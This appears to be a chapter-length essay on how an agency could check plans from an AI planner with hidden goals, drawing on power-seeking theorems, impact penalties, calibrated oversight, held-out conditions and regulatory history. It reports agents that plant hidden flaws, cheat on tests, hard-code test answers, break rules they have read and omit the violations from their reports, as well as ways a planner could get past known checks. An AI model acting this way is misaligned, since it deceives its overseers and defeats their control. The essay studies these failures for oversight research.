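Each check so far looks for one kind of trouble, such as overspending or an organism outside its region. A check on power-seeking could be much broader. If the crop planner has a hidden goal, the agency can't search the plan for steps that serve it. But the agency could look for steps that gain the planner more money, more computers or more time before anyone switches it off, because these would help with almost any goal. Researchers call behaviour that is useful for many goals *instrumentally convergent*.

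Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, conjectured in 2008 that advanced AI systems would tend to gain power for this reason. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this a general thesis in 2012. His list of convergent behaviours includes self-preservation, protecting one's goals from change, and acquiring resources. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a machine that turns the planet into computers to prove a theorem.

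### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) expresses the idea mathematically. An agent moves between a finite number of states. A *reward function* assigns a reward to each state and represents the agent's goal. An *optimal policy* is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible.

Alex Turner's post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* illustrates this with a small game:

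```
start --> candy
start --> wait --> chocolate
          wait --> hug
```

Candy, chocolate and the hug are endings, and the agent stays in whichever one it reaches. Suppose the agent cares about the long run, so only the ending matters, and the endings are worth 3, 2 and 1 in one of six possible orders.

| Candy | Chocolate | Hug | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Take the candy |
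| 3 | 1 | 2 | Take the candy |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Wait |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Wait |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Wait |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Wait |

Waiting is best in four of the six shuffles, because it leads to two of the three endings. The general theorem applies the same reasoning to every way of shuffling any reward function's rewards among the states. If the endings that one choice leads to include a relabelled copy of the endings that another leads to, and certain other conditions hold, then at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the first choice as favour the second. Shutdown is usually a single ending, while staying on leads to many, so most reward functions favour staying on.

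Turner and colleagues define the *power* of a state as the best result the agent could get from there, averaged over many possible goals. If each ending's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the best of *n* endings is worth *n*/(*n* + 1) on average. The agent therefore has a power of 1/2 after taking the candy and 2/3 while it waits.

However, more power isn't always better for the agent's goal. In another of the paper's examples, one state gives access to three endings and a second gives quicker access to two of them. The first state has more power, but the second is better for two-thirds of goals, because going through the first would take longer.

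### What the critics dispute

The theorems apply to agents that act optimally and can see everything relevant about their situation. Turner and colleagues caution that trained systems rarely act optimally, and that the results don't prove a superintelligent AI would seek power. They also note that designers try to choose good reward functions, so we shouldn't expect a random row of the table. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) later extended the result to many agents that don't act optimally, as long as designers could redirect them towards different goals.

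Turner himself is now one of the critics. In 2023 he added a note to his post saying that its narrow technical claims are correct but that it is "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gives an unrealistic picture of what rewards do in training. A reward shapes a system's behaviour, but the system need not end up with reward as its goal. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he says this mistake led him to misdirect thousands of hours into proving such theorems.

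In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad objects to the counting. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If real agents behaved like that, designers could solve the shutdown problem by offering them Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, the number of states is little help in predicting what it will do, and the argument about shutdown loses its force too.

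He also doubts that shuffling goals reveals much about any actual agent. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers on paper doesn't show that the person nearly became a robber. And agents usually care about several things. Thorstad, for example, wouldn't rob a bank, even though money would help him with many of his goals.

*The Veto Variable* (2026), a preprint, builds on the instrumental convergence thesis but acknowledges that knowing the direction of an incentive without its strength isn't enough to predict behaviour. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the thesis but thinks it may predict little, because without knowing an agent's goals, we can't always tell which of its options gives it more power.

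Most of this matters more for forecasting than for checking plans. The agency can reject a plan that would leave the planner in control of twelve laboratories without knowing how many AI systems want laboratories. But the check works only if harmful plans gain power more often than harmless ones, and the theorems don't establish that. They count harmful and harmless goals together, and an agent that wants to save the whales also benefits from keeping its options open.

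### Attainable utility preservation

A check also needs a way to measure gains in power. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) designed attainable utility preservation (AUP), one of the impact measures that subagents can evade, for the related purpose of limiting the damage from a badly chosen reward function. They give the agent several *auxiliary goals* besides its task. The agent doesn't pursue these goals, but it receives a penalty whenever an action changes how well it could pursue them.

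Let *Q*ᵢ(*a*) be the most reward the agent could expect to collect for auxiliary goal *i* if it takes action *a* now. Then

penalty = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*a*) − *Q*ᵢ(nothing)|

adjusted reward = task reward − λ × penalty / Σ *Q*ᵢ(nothing)

Both sums run over all the auxiliary goals. The number λ sets how much the penalty matters, and the division stops the result from depending on the units of reward.

Suppose the crop planner can lease a laboratory, which would make it better at raising seedlings but take staff away from surveying fields.

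| Auxiliary goal | *Q* if it does nothing | *Q* if it leases | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise seedlings | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| Survey fields | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| **Total** | **16** | | **6** |

With λ at 0.67, the value used in the main experiments, the deduction is 0.67 × 6/16, or about 0.25. If the lease earns a task reward of 0.2, the adjusted reward is −0.05, so the planner does better on this step alone by doing nothing. If only losses counted, the deduction would be about 0.08 and the planner would sign the lease.

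The measure counts gains, even though nobody minds if an agent gets better at what people want, because a measure that penalises only losses would let an agent disable its off switch without penalty. If the agent will be switched off unless it acts, disabling the switch greatly increases what it can do compared with doing nothing.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds, comparing it with an ordinary reward-seeking agent and with one using relative reachability, which penalises making states harder to reach.

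| Side effect to avoid | AUP | Relative reachability | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Bumping into a person | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Disabling an off switch | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Saving a vase, then putting it back to be broken | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Relative reachability failed two tests because of design choices that can be changed. The tested version counted only losses, so it did not penalize the agent for disabling the off switch. Its baseline was a world without the agent, so the agent put the vase back. The researchers expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used AUP's design choices.

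The auxiliary goals were generated at random, and in one test as few as five were enough to prevent the side effect. This is the best evidence that such a penalty can work without anyone specifying what to protect. But the agents that passed all five tests had a perfect model of the next nine steps. A version without such a model failed the off-switch test because it compared actions only one step ahead. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on, with each later point worth 0.4% less than the one before. Disabling the switch now is worth 250 points, and doing nothing now but disabling it next step is worth 249. The agent is therefore penalized for a change of only 1 point, although the real choice is between 250 points and being switched off.

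In 2020 Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Prasad Tadepalli tested AUP in SafeLife, a set of larger, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die according to simple rules. With a single random auxiliary goal, their agent completed its tasks while avoiding many side effects. But the worlds were still simulated, and the penalty was still part of the agent's own reward. A planner with a hidden goal has no reason to apply the penalty to itself, so someone else would have to calculate and enforce it.

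### Letting overseers set the penalty

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give that job to a group of overseers, which can be smaller AI models or any other programs that produce a score. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, compares each proposed action with a cautious default. For every overseer, it takes the difference between the two scores, ignoring the sign, and adds up the differences to get a penalty. It then chooses the action with the highest value of

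usefulness − λ × penalty

The method also adjusts λ as it goes. The operator picks a target rate of harm, α, and after each action

new λ = old λ + η × (harm − α)

where harm is between 0 and 1 and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 5% and η at 0.3, a fully harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel one harmful action, which works out at one in twenty, the target rate.

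The guarantee is that over the first *n* actions

average harm ≤ α + ((λ_safe − λ_start)/η + 1)/*n*

where λ_safe is a level at which the method always picks the default. If λ starts at 0, λ_safe is 3 and η is 0.3, the extra term is 11/*n*, or about 3.7 percentage points after 300 actions. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations, but it depends on several assumptions:

- The default never causes harm.
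- At least one overseer scores every other action differently from the default. If a harmful action got the same scores as the default, its penalty would be zero and no value of λ would stop it.
- The controller finds out how much harm each action caused. Overman and Bayati prove weaker bounds for noisy or delayed reports.

The guarantee also covers only the average. Overman and Bayati say the method is less suited to very rare catastrophes. A 5% target permits an average of one harmful action in twenty, and if that action releases an organism that nobody can contain, nineteen harmless actions don't undo the damage.

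The main experiment used 300 real software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. For each, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a quick fix, a moderate one and a thorough one. Half the time, on average, the agent had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the thorough fix. Ten overseers running on a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, each saw the proposed fix and four random files from the project. The quick fix was the default.

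For comparison, the last column below uses their figures to calculate how many problems a reviewer could expect to solve by choosing at random between the quick and thorough fixes, picking the thorough one just often enough to accept the same share of flaws.

| Method | Flawed fixes accepted | Problems solved | Solved by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the quick fix | 0.0% | 12.0% | – |
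| Target of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the thorough fix | 55.0% | 29.0% | – |

The method kept the share of flawed fixes close to its target, as promised, but it solved only about one to four more problems out of 300 than random choice would have. Most of the control over flawed fixes seems to have come from feedback after each choice on whether the fix contained a planted flaw. The researchers could provide this feedback because they had planted the flaws. An agency wouldn't have that information about a planner's hidden goal, at least until the harm was visible.

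The overseers were more useful in *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a text game with moral choices from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark. An unrestricted agent committed violations at a rate of 21.5% and scored 54.0. With a target of 15%, the rate fell to 12.7% and the score was 55.5, but the difference in score was well within the variation between runs. With a stricter target of 5%, the rate was 6.2%, slightly above the target, and the score fell to 39.5. The same AI model played the game and, in separate calls, counted the violations, so these results also depend on its judgement.

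The overseers in these experiments looked for suspicious code and unethical choices, and none measured power. The method can find harms that a power check would miss, but the agency has to know which harms to look for and choose overseers that can recognise them.

### Harmful goals that need little power

The planted flaws show that doing harm doesn't always require extra power. The agent already had permission to write the code, so it needed no additional money, access or time. A crop planner could also have harmful goals that require no extra power.

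| Hidden goal | What the planner would need | Would a check on power hinder it? |
|---|---|---|
| Control the region's seed supply for decades | Land, contracts and protection from shutdown | Yes, at almost every stage |
| Keep a network of laboratories for later use | Buildings, staff and logins that outlast the programme | Yes, if somebody counts what is left over |
| Ruin one farmer's harvest | A wrong date in a timetable it is already writing | Hardly |
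| Tell a buyer which farms have the disease | One message | Hardly |

The checks hinder large, lasting goals most, especially goals that people would resist once they noticed. A planner with such a goal needs resources for a long time and has to prevent people from stopping it. Tarsney likewise concludes that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. But AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* notes that, while a system that always maximises one quantity may have a reason to control anything that affects that quantity, it is unclear whether the weaker kinds of goal-directedness that training and markets favour would lead to the same drive.

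This is a reasonable trade for the agency, because a power check hinders some of the goals whose results would be hardest to recover from, while a ruined harvest is limited to one farm. But a planner that wanted to spread the organism beyond the region might need only one release in the wrong place, which would be permanent without giving the planner any power.

The check also depends on somebody's estimate of what the planner could do. In the grid worlds, the agents learned over thousands of practice runs how well they could pursue each auxiliary goal. The agency has no practice runs, and it may not know what a laboratory would let the planner do. If it asks the planner, it relies on the party it is checking. It can count laboratories, logins and contracts instead, but then it has to guess which of them matter, because two laboratories might give the planner nothing new while one password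 might give it control of the seed store.

Honest plans also gain power. The crop programme needs contractors, a stock of the organism and access to forty fields, so by midsummer the planner can do much more than it could in March. A penalty strong enough to prevent this would also prevent the programme. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, agents with λ above 1 never reached their goal, because reaching it ended the run and their ability to do anything else. The agency could allow the resources that the approved steps need and object only to the rest, but if it can't follow how a plan works, it may not know which resources those are.

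## How much do the checks constrain a planner with hidden goals?

How much the agency should trust a plan that passes its checks depends on how often harmful plans pass compared with harmless ones. A planner that knows the checks can make harmful plans pass more often.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose the agency receives 1,000 plans, of which 10% are harmful. Its check passes 95% of the harmless plans and 20% of the harmful ones, so 855 harmless plans and 20 harmful ones get through. About 2.3% of the plans that pass are harmful, down from 10% of those received.

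These figures assume that nobody wrote a plan with the check in mind. A planner with a hidden goal could test its drafts first and submit a harmful one only if it passes. All 100 harmful plans would then pass, along with the same 855 harmless ones, so about 10.5% of the plans that pass would be harmful. The agency would be slightly worse off than with no check, because it would have rejected only 45 plans, all of them harmless.

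Many planners will fall somewhere between these extremes.

| Harmful plans that pass the check | Share of passing plans that are harmful |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 80% | 8.6% |
| 95% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 10.5% |

The general rule is

odds of harm after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of harmful plans / pass rate of harmless plans)

At 95% the two pass rates are equal, and the agency learns nothing from a pass.

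Adding more checks of the same kind does not help if planners know the checks and can still find harmful plans that pass them all. With three independent checks at the original pass rates, only 0.8% of harmful plans pass all three when planners ignore the checks, and about 0.1% of the plans that pass are harmful. But when planners can find harmful plans that satisfy all three, about 11.5% of the plans that pass are harmful. That share is higher than with one check because the three checks together reject 14% of harmless plans.

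The extra checks make the search longer. A planner that drew harmful plans at random would need five attempts on average to pass one check, 125 to pass three and 15,625 to pass six. A human fraudster might give up, but a computer program might not. A planner that understands the checks also doesn't have to guess at random. Six checks would also reject about a quarter of the harmless plans.

Checks that the planner knows about solve the problem only if no harmful plan can pass them. The earlier budget proof ruled out all overspending, so it made no difference whether the planner had read it.

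### What enforced limits still cap

An enforced limit works even when harmful plans can't be told from harmless ones. If the programme can draw on only one account, which contains £100,000, and 10.5% of the plans that pass are harmful, the expected loss from the account is at most £10,500 per passing plan.

A cap on money doesn't limit other kinds of harm, and some effects have no cap. Suppose the programme's final report says the disease is no longer a threat and advises the national ministry to stop paying farmers to store the old crop's seed. The advice costs nothing and requires no new contract. If the ministry follows it, the old seed could disappear nationwide, and the loss could be far larger than the programme's budget. The agency could forbid the planner to give policy advice, but good advice may be part of what the agency wanted. It could instead ask the ministry to act only on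 field results that somebody else has collected, but that would be another check on evidence, which the planner might anticipate.

Limits on software have the same weakness. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got through a gap in the company's network restrictions, and paused similar work with its most capable models while it investigated. The restrictions could block the agent only on the routes they covered.

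### Obeying the letter and defeating the purpose

People leave a lot unsaid when they write rules because they expect others to use common sense. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes designers of simulated worlds making this mistake. A human player may respect limits that nobody programmed, but an AI agent is bound only by those built into the simulation. A plan can therefore meet every written condition and still cause the harm the conditions were meant to prevent.

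A planner blocked by a rule may move to the closest plan that the rule misses. Yudkowsky calls this the "nearest unblocked strategy". Arbital's article of that name illustrates it with an AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first the AI tells jokes and helps people with their rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it thinks of giving them heroin. Its programmers penalise heroin, so it plans to use cocaine. They penalise every drug on the prohibited list, and it considers inventing a new one. Each penalty seems to work until the AI becomes capable enough to think of another option.

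The AI chose heroin because heroin scored very highly on its goal. When a check blocks that plan, the AI turns to a similar one because that one is likely to score almost as highly. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* adds that the replacement may be just as dangerous.

According to Arbital, the problem should be expected when three conditions hold:

- The AI searches for whatever best achieves its goal.
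- It has too many options for people to examine. In noughts and crosses, a designer who bans the centre square can confirm that no other square serves the same purpose. Nobody can do this for every drug.
- People can't state exactly what they want. Chess has an enormous number of positions, but a chess program doesn't need endless patches, because the rules define checkmate exactly.

A reviewer may reject a plan and let the planner try again, as SOTERIA does after naming the broken rule. This helps an honest planner correct a mistake, but a planner with a hidden goal may return a plan that keeps the goal and changes only the part that broke the rule.

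Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote in reply to the article that an AI built to maximise something while avoiding a list of bad methods "looks totally doomed", so he expects sensible developers to build something else. Yudkowsky suspects that the alternatives will also end up searching for the best of many options. The agency can't wait for them to settle this, because it didn't build the planner and doesn't know how it chooses.

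Arbital recommends listing what an AI may do instead of what it may not. The agency's lists of approved fields and suppliers work this way. They leave fewer gaps than a list of bans would, but a planner could still do harm with approved items, for example by treating an approved field on the wrong date.

A badly chosen measurement can also defeat a rule's purpose. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model works in customer service and must end each conversation by sending a link where the customer can rate it. A model that cares about its rating could leave out the link when the customer is angry, which could raise its average rating without any customer getting better help. The test compares how often the model omits the link with hostile and friendly customers.

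The crop programme has a similar weakness if the agency judges it by the number of diseased plants that inspectors report. That number falls if the disease retreats, but also if inspectors make fewer visits. The agency can prevent this by requiring a set number of visits. A less obvious flaw might go unnoticed for years and then matter once the agency uses a more capable planner. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* found that training an agent on an imperfect measure beyond some critical point often makes its real performance worse.

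Harm can also build up over many steps that each obey the rules. Suppose the agency lets the planner raise the dose of a treatment by at most 5% a week. If the planner uses the full allowance every week, after 26 weeks the dose will be 1.05²⁶, or about 3.6, times the original. A second limit, on the total increase from the original dose, would prevent this, but the agency has to recognize that it needs to track the total.

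### Conditions the planner does not know

If the problem is that the planner knows the check, the agency could withhold part of it. Jeremy Gillen, an AI safety researcher, developed this idea in *Detect Goodhart and shut down* (2025). The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to become unreliable once people make it a target.

Gillen borrows the method from machine learning. A model can fit its training examples closely in ways that don't apply to new ones. To detect this, developers keep some examples out of training and test the model on them afterwards. If it does well on them, it has probably learned something general.

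To do the same for a plan, people have to describe what they want in more ways than the planner needs. In Gillen's example, somebody asks an AI for coffee. The planner gets one condition, that there will be hot coffee on the user's desk in five minutes. The reviewer keeps back others, including these:

- The building's use of energy, water and gas stays within its normal range.
- There are no loud noises in the house.
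- The number of people in the house stays the same.
- People nearby spend about as much money as usual.
- The AI boils the water in the kitchen kettle.

An ordinary plan for making coffee will pass all of these checks without being designed to. If a plan fails one, the planner may have found a strange way to meet the stated goal, and the reviewer should look at the goal again before anyone carries out the plan.

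The crop agency could tell the planner about the budget and the target for diseased plants, but keep secret its conditions on bee numbers, seed prices and the farmers' use of water. It wouldn't have to follow the planner's reasoning, but it would need its own forecast of how the plan would affect each of these. Making those forecasts may be no easier than forecasting where the organism will spread. The method works best for conditions that the agency can measure in a small trial or check from the plan's text, such as whether the plan uses more water than last year.

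Gillen points out that the reviewer can spoil the test by reusing it. If the agency rewrites the goal after each failure until a plan passes, it has in effect trained on the test. A commenter on his post compares the right response to NASA's treatment of Space Shuttle software, as Richard Feynman described it in 1986. A separate group tested the finished software as a sceptical customer would. Any error the group found counted as very serious, and engineers corrected it and studied how it had arisen. Feynman wrote that the group had found errors only about six times. Similarly, when a plan fails a held-out condition, the agency should ask how its stated goal went wrong.

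### Held-out tests for software

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference held-out tests make when AI agents write software. Its 30 tasks range from a small program that reads data files to an entire operating system. The agents received a written specification and a set of tests that mostly checked one feature at a time. The researchers held back a second set that combined the same features, as real users would. The specification required these combinations, so a correct program would pass both sets.

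The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their programs often failed the hidden ones. On one database task, a program passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones. The largest gaps between the two pass rates grew with the size of the task, by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, however.

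The most blatant case was a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The agent's version only looked up stored answers to the visible test programs. It scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones. The software managing the search kept the version with the stored answers because it scored higher on the visible tests.

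Showing the agents more tests had mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues added combined features to the visible tests, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9. On the compiler task it grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it hardly changed. One explanation may be that showing agents more checks helps only when doing the work properly is the easiest way to pass them.

Much of the gap that Zhao and colleagues call "reward hacking" may be due to lack of skill. Deliberate exploits were rare, and weaker models had larger gaps. More often, the agents built each feature separately, and the features didn't work together. The hidden tests are still useful to a reviewer, because they exposed both kinds of bad program without anyone having to understand the code. However, none of the agents was known to have a harmful hidden goal, and a harmful program could pass every hidden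 test if none of the tests covered the harm.

### Putting the test into the planner's goal

Gillen concedes that his basic method fails if the planner knows that somebody will test its plan on further conditions. A clever planner will then treat the test as an obstacle to overcome. Keeping the conditions secret may still make its task harder, because it has to guess which ones to prepare for. But it may guess well, especially if the agency uses the same kinds of condition every year.

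He proposes changing the planner's goal from *g* to "if *g* is correctly specified, achieve *g*; otherwise, shut down." To find out which applies, the planner works out what plan it would produce if *g* were its only goal and it expected to carry out the plan immediately. It then tests that plan on the held-out conditions. If the plan passes, the planner pursues *g*. If not, it shuts itself down.

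Gillen compares this to a medical test. Patients may hope for a particular result, but they don't tamper with the sample, because they need to know whether to start treatment. The planner should likewise want an accurate result, because its goal depends on the answer. As a precaution, the designers could make shutting down worth more to the planner than achieving *g*, so that if it did cheat, it would cheat in favor of shutting down.

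Another commenter doubts that the planner would leave the test alone. A useful planner must prefer some plans over others, such as a plan that produces a cure in one year over a plan that takes two. If its preferences are complete and consistent, it can't rank shutting down as equal to both. If it ranks shutting down as equal to the two-year plan, it must prefer the one-year plan to shutting down, so it might try to help that plan pass. If it ranks shutting down as equal to the one-year plan, it must prefer shutting down to the two-year plan, so it might try to make that plan fail. The commenter adds that patients want accurate results only because the truth serves goals they already have.

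Gillen replies that he designed the conditional goal so that the truth would advance it. That seems right if the planner has this goal and treats the correctness of *g* as a fact that it can discover but not change. He admits that specifying such a belief inside an advanced AI could be very difficult. The scheme also depends on the imaginary planner not finding out about the test. Gillen thinks this is feasible because game-playing programs routinely predict what an opponent would do without confusing the opponent's knowledge with their own.

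A third objection is that there may be no principled difference between exploiting a badly stated goal and finding a clever solution. People choose between the two descriptions based on whether they like the result. Gillen answers that a plan exploits the goal if it depends on a difference between what people said and what they wanted. The held-out conditions can detect this as long as they contain only things that people want. His own list doesn't quite meet that standard, because it requires the water to come from the kitchen kettle, which few people care about. That condition would reject a good cup of coffee made another way. Gillen accepts that his post may have included too many conditions of this kind, which can also rule out inventive plans.

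A more basic problem for the crop agency is that the repair, according to Gillen, requires an AI that people understand well enough to modify. An agency that understood the planner well enough to rewrite its goal would have much less reason to worry about a hidden one. The agency can use held-out conditions without that understanding, but then it can't guard against a planner that expects them.

### How AI systems treated rules in 2026

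Experiments and incidents in 2026 show that AI agents often break rules they have read. These cases don't show how often agents have hidden goals, because in most of them the agents seem to have been trying to complete the task they were given.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, gave 12 openly available models office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule. One kind of task, for example, was to make a payment that still lacked a required signature. To follow the rules, an agent had to do part of the work, then stop and report. In half of the runs summarised below, the software told the agent to finish the job and sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early.

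| Where the agent found the rule | Runs with a violation, no push to persist | Runs with a violation, with the push |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

When the agents were pushed to persist, 98.3% of their violations of document rules came after the rule had appeared on their screen. In a sample that another model classified, 89% of the agents had written the rule down before breaking it. They most often gave the user's goal as their reason. Their final reports often left out the violation, so someone reviewing only the report could have thought nothing was wrong.

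When agents were pushed to persist, the rate at which they violated document rules ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b. The tasks put unusual pressure on agents to break the rule, since they could never both obey it and finish, but a real planner may face the same conflict. Agents could break the rule because the tools accepted the forbidden commands. A monitor that blocked payments without a second signature would have stopped any model from making them through the monitored tool.

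Threatening a penalty for an action may not work as well as blocking it. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested twelve models as purchasing assistants for companies. They found that specifying a penalty for breaking a law could lead a model to weigh the costs and benefits of compliance, which sometimes favoured breaking the law. Writing the rule into the model's standing instructions was not enough alone to make it comply.

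More capable systems have had similar problems. The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulated computer networks, without OpenAI's usual safeguards. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* (2026), in 29.2% of runs the model carried out a type of attack that nobody had authorised, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It sometimes reasoned that an action was out of bounds but went ahead anyway, on the grounds that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. The second excuse relies on the gap between a rule's wording and its purpose. The institute cautioned that the model might have behaved differently because it suspected it was in a simulation.

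In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. In internal tests, the model had been worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised task and at describing what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. Digital Trends notes that the model had also become less likely to stop before finishing a task. Lee and colleagues found the same tension when they pushed agents to persist.

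Rule-breaking can also make it hard to tell what a system can do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. It tried to estimate the model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes.

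| How METR counts the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures | About 11 hours |
| Leaving them out | About 71 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. The same runs gave very different results depending on how the evaluators treated cheating, and they could account only for the cheating they detected.

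METR nevertheless took some reassurance from how openly the model misbehaved. It reasoned that if OpenAI could detect and report these faults, OpenAI would probably also detect more worrying ones, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR partly credits OpenAI's decision not to train the model against its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering. That reasoning serves as a held-out signal because the model has had less pressure to make it look good. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says it changed no conclusions in response.

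For the same reason, METR says it could become more concerned if future models show far fewer faults, since they might just have learned to avoid detection. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (2026) reports that OpenAI will keep the same underlying model, investigate what caused the problems and use training that rewards correct behaviour. If a later version does well on the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, OpenAI will need evidence that it didn't use in training to tell whether the model has stopped misbehaving or become better at hiding it.

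## Should rules prescribe the means or the result?

The wording of a rule affects how easily a planner can get round it, and also what the reviewer has to know to apply it. Suppose a building authority wants to stop fires from spreading between flats. It could write any of three kinds of rule:

- A *prescriptive* rule sets the means. The wall between two flats must be brick, at least 100 millimetres thick.
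- A *performance-based* rule sets the result. The wall must hold back a fire for an hour.
- A *management-based* rule makes the builder write a fire-safety plan and follow it.

An inspector can check the first rule with a tape measure. The authority must have found out beforehand that 100 millimetres of brick is enough, but the inspector doesn't need to know why. But the rule also bans a thinner panel of some new material, even if the panel would last two hours.

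The second rule allows the panel, but somebody has to test it. Laboratories build a sample wall into the front of a furnace and heat it so that after *t* minutes

temperature in °C = 20 + 345 × log₁₀(8*t* + 1)

which comes to about 945 degrees after an hour. The wall fails if flames get through or if its far side warms by more than 140 degrees on average. The test covers only the sample. If a plumber later cuts holes in the real wall for pipes, the flats have a wall that nobody has tested.

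*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) examines the third kind of rule in food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection. Coglianese and Lazer suggest that regulators ask whether they can measure the result and whether the firms are alike. If regulators can measure the result, a performance-based rule makes sense. If they can't, but the firms are similar enough for one remedy to suit them all, they can prescribe that remedy. Management-based rules are for the remaining cases, in which the firms differ and the result is hard to measure. Each firm then has to use its knowledge of its own operations to find the dangers.

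This gives the regulator more work, because it has to read the plans, judge whether they are good and check whether firms follow them. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that the regulator must intervene at several stages of production, and that it is often unclear what counts as good management. The results can also fade. The economist Lori Bennear found in 2007 that factories in American states that required pollution-prevention plans cut their toxic releases by more than factories elsewhere, but only for about six years.

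### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand adopted a performance-based building code under its Building Act of 1991. The code required roofs and outer walls to keep out water that could cause undue dampness or damage. Cladding had to last at least 15 years and the structural frame at least 50. Designers could copy a published solution that counted as complying, or persuade the local council or a private certifier that a different design would meet the code.

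Over the next decade, builders put up many houses with smooth plaster-like walls, narrow eaves and no drainage gap behind the cladding. Rain got in through cracks and joints, couldn't get out, and rotted the timber. In 2009 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that about 42,000 homes were affected, with a range of 22,000 to 89,000, and put the cost at NZ$11.3 billion.

The code required the right result, which was walls that keep water out. But an inspector looking at a new wall couldn't see whether it would still do so in 15 years. By the time the walls failed, many developers had shut down the companies that built them, so owners pursued the councils instead. Penalizing a firm for a bad result works poorly when the firm no longer exists by the time the result appears.

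The performance-based code was one cause, and a bad rule about means was another. During the 1990s, a technical standard that builders could follow began to allow frames of untreated pine, which rots quickly once it is wet. The government's fixes to the rules were also mostly about means. From 2004 it brought back treated timber for most framing, and its published solutions called for a drained gap behind the cladding on riskier walls, both of which an inspector can see before the building is exposed to rain.

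### Volkswagen's test-detecting software

American rules limited Volkswagen's diesel cars to 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile and left the choice of engine and filters to the company. Regulators could measure emissions before a car went on sale. The cars met the limit in the laboratory, where they ran on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds.

The engine software used that sequence to detect the test. It monitored inputs such as the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and whether anyone was turning the steering wheel. When the readings matched a test, it ran the emission controls in full. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars fitted with portable instruments. One Volkswagen exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35.

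The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made the Volkswagen case public on 18 September 2015. MacDougald describes the shock at the news that the company had admitted installing the software, known as a defeat device. About 11 million cars worldwide had it. *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, by Coglianese and Nash, points out that this was not the first such case. In 1998 the EPA had sued the leading makers of heavy diesel engines, whose engines also performed better in the test than on the motorway. Those companies agreed to pay $83 million, and Volkswagen's case brought a judgment of $14.7 billion.

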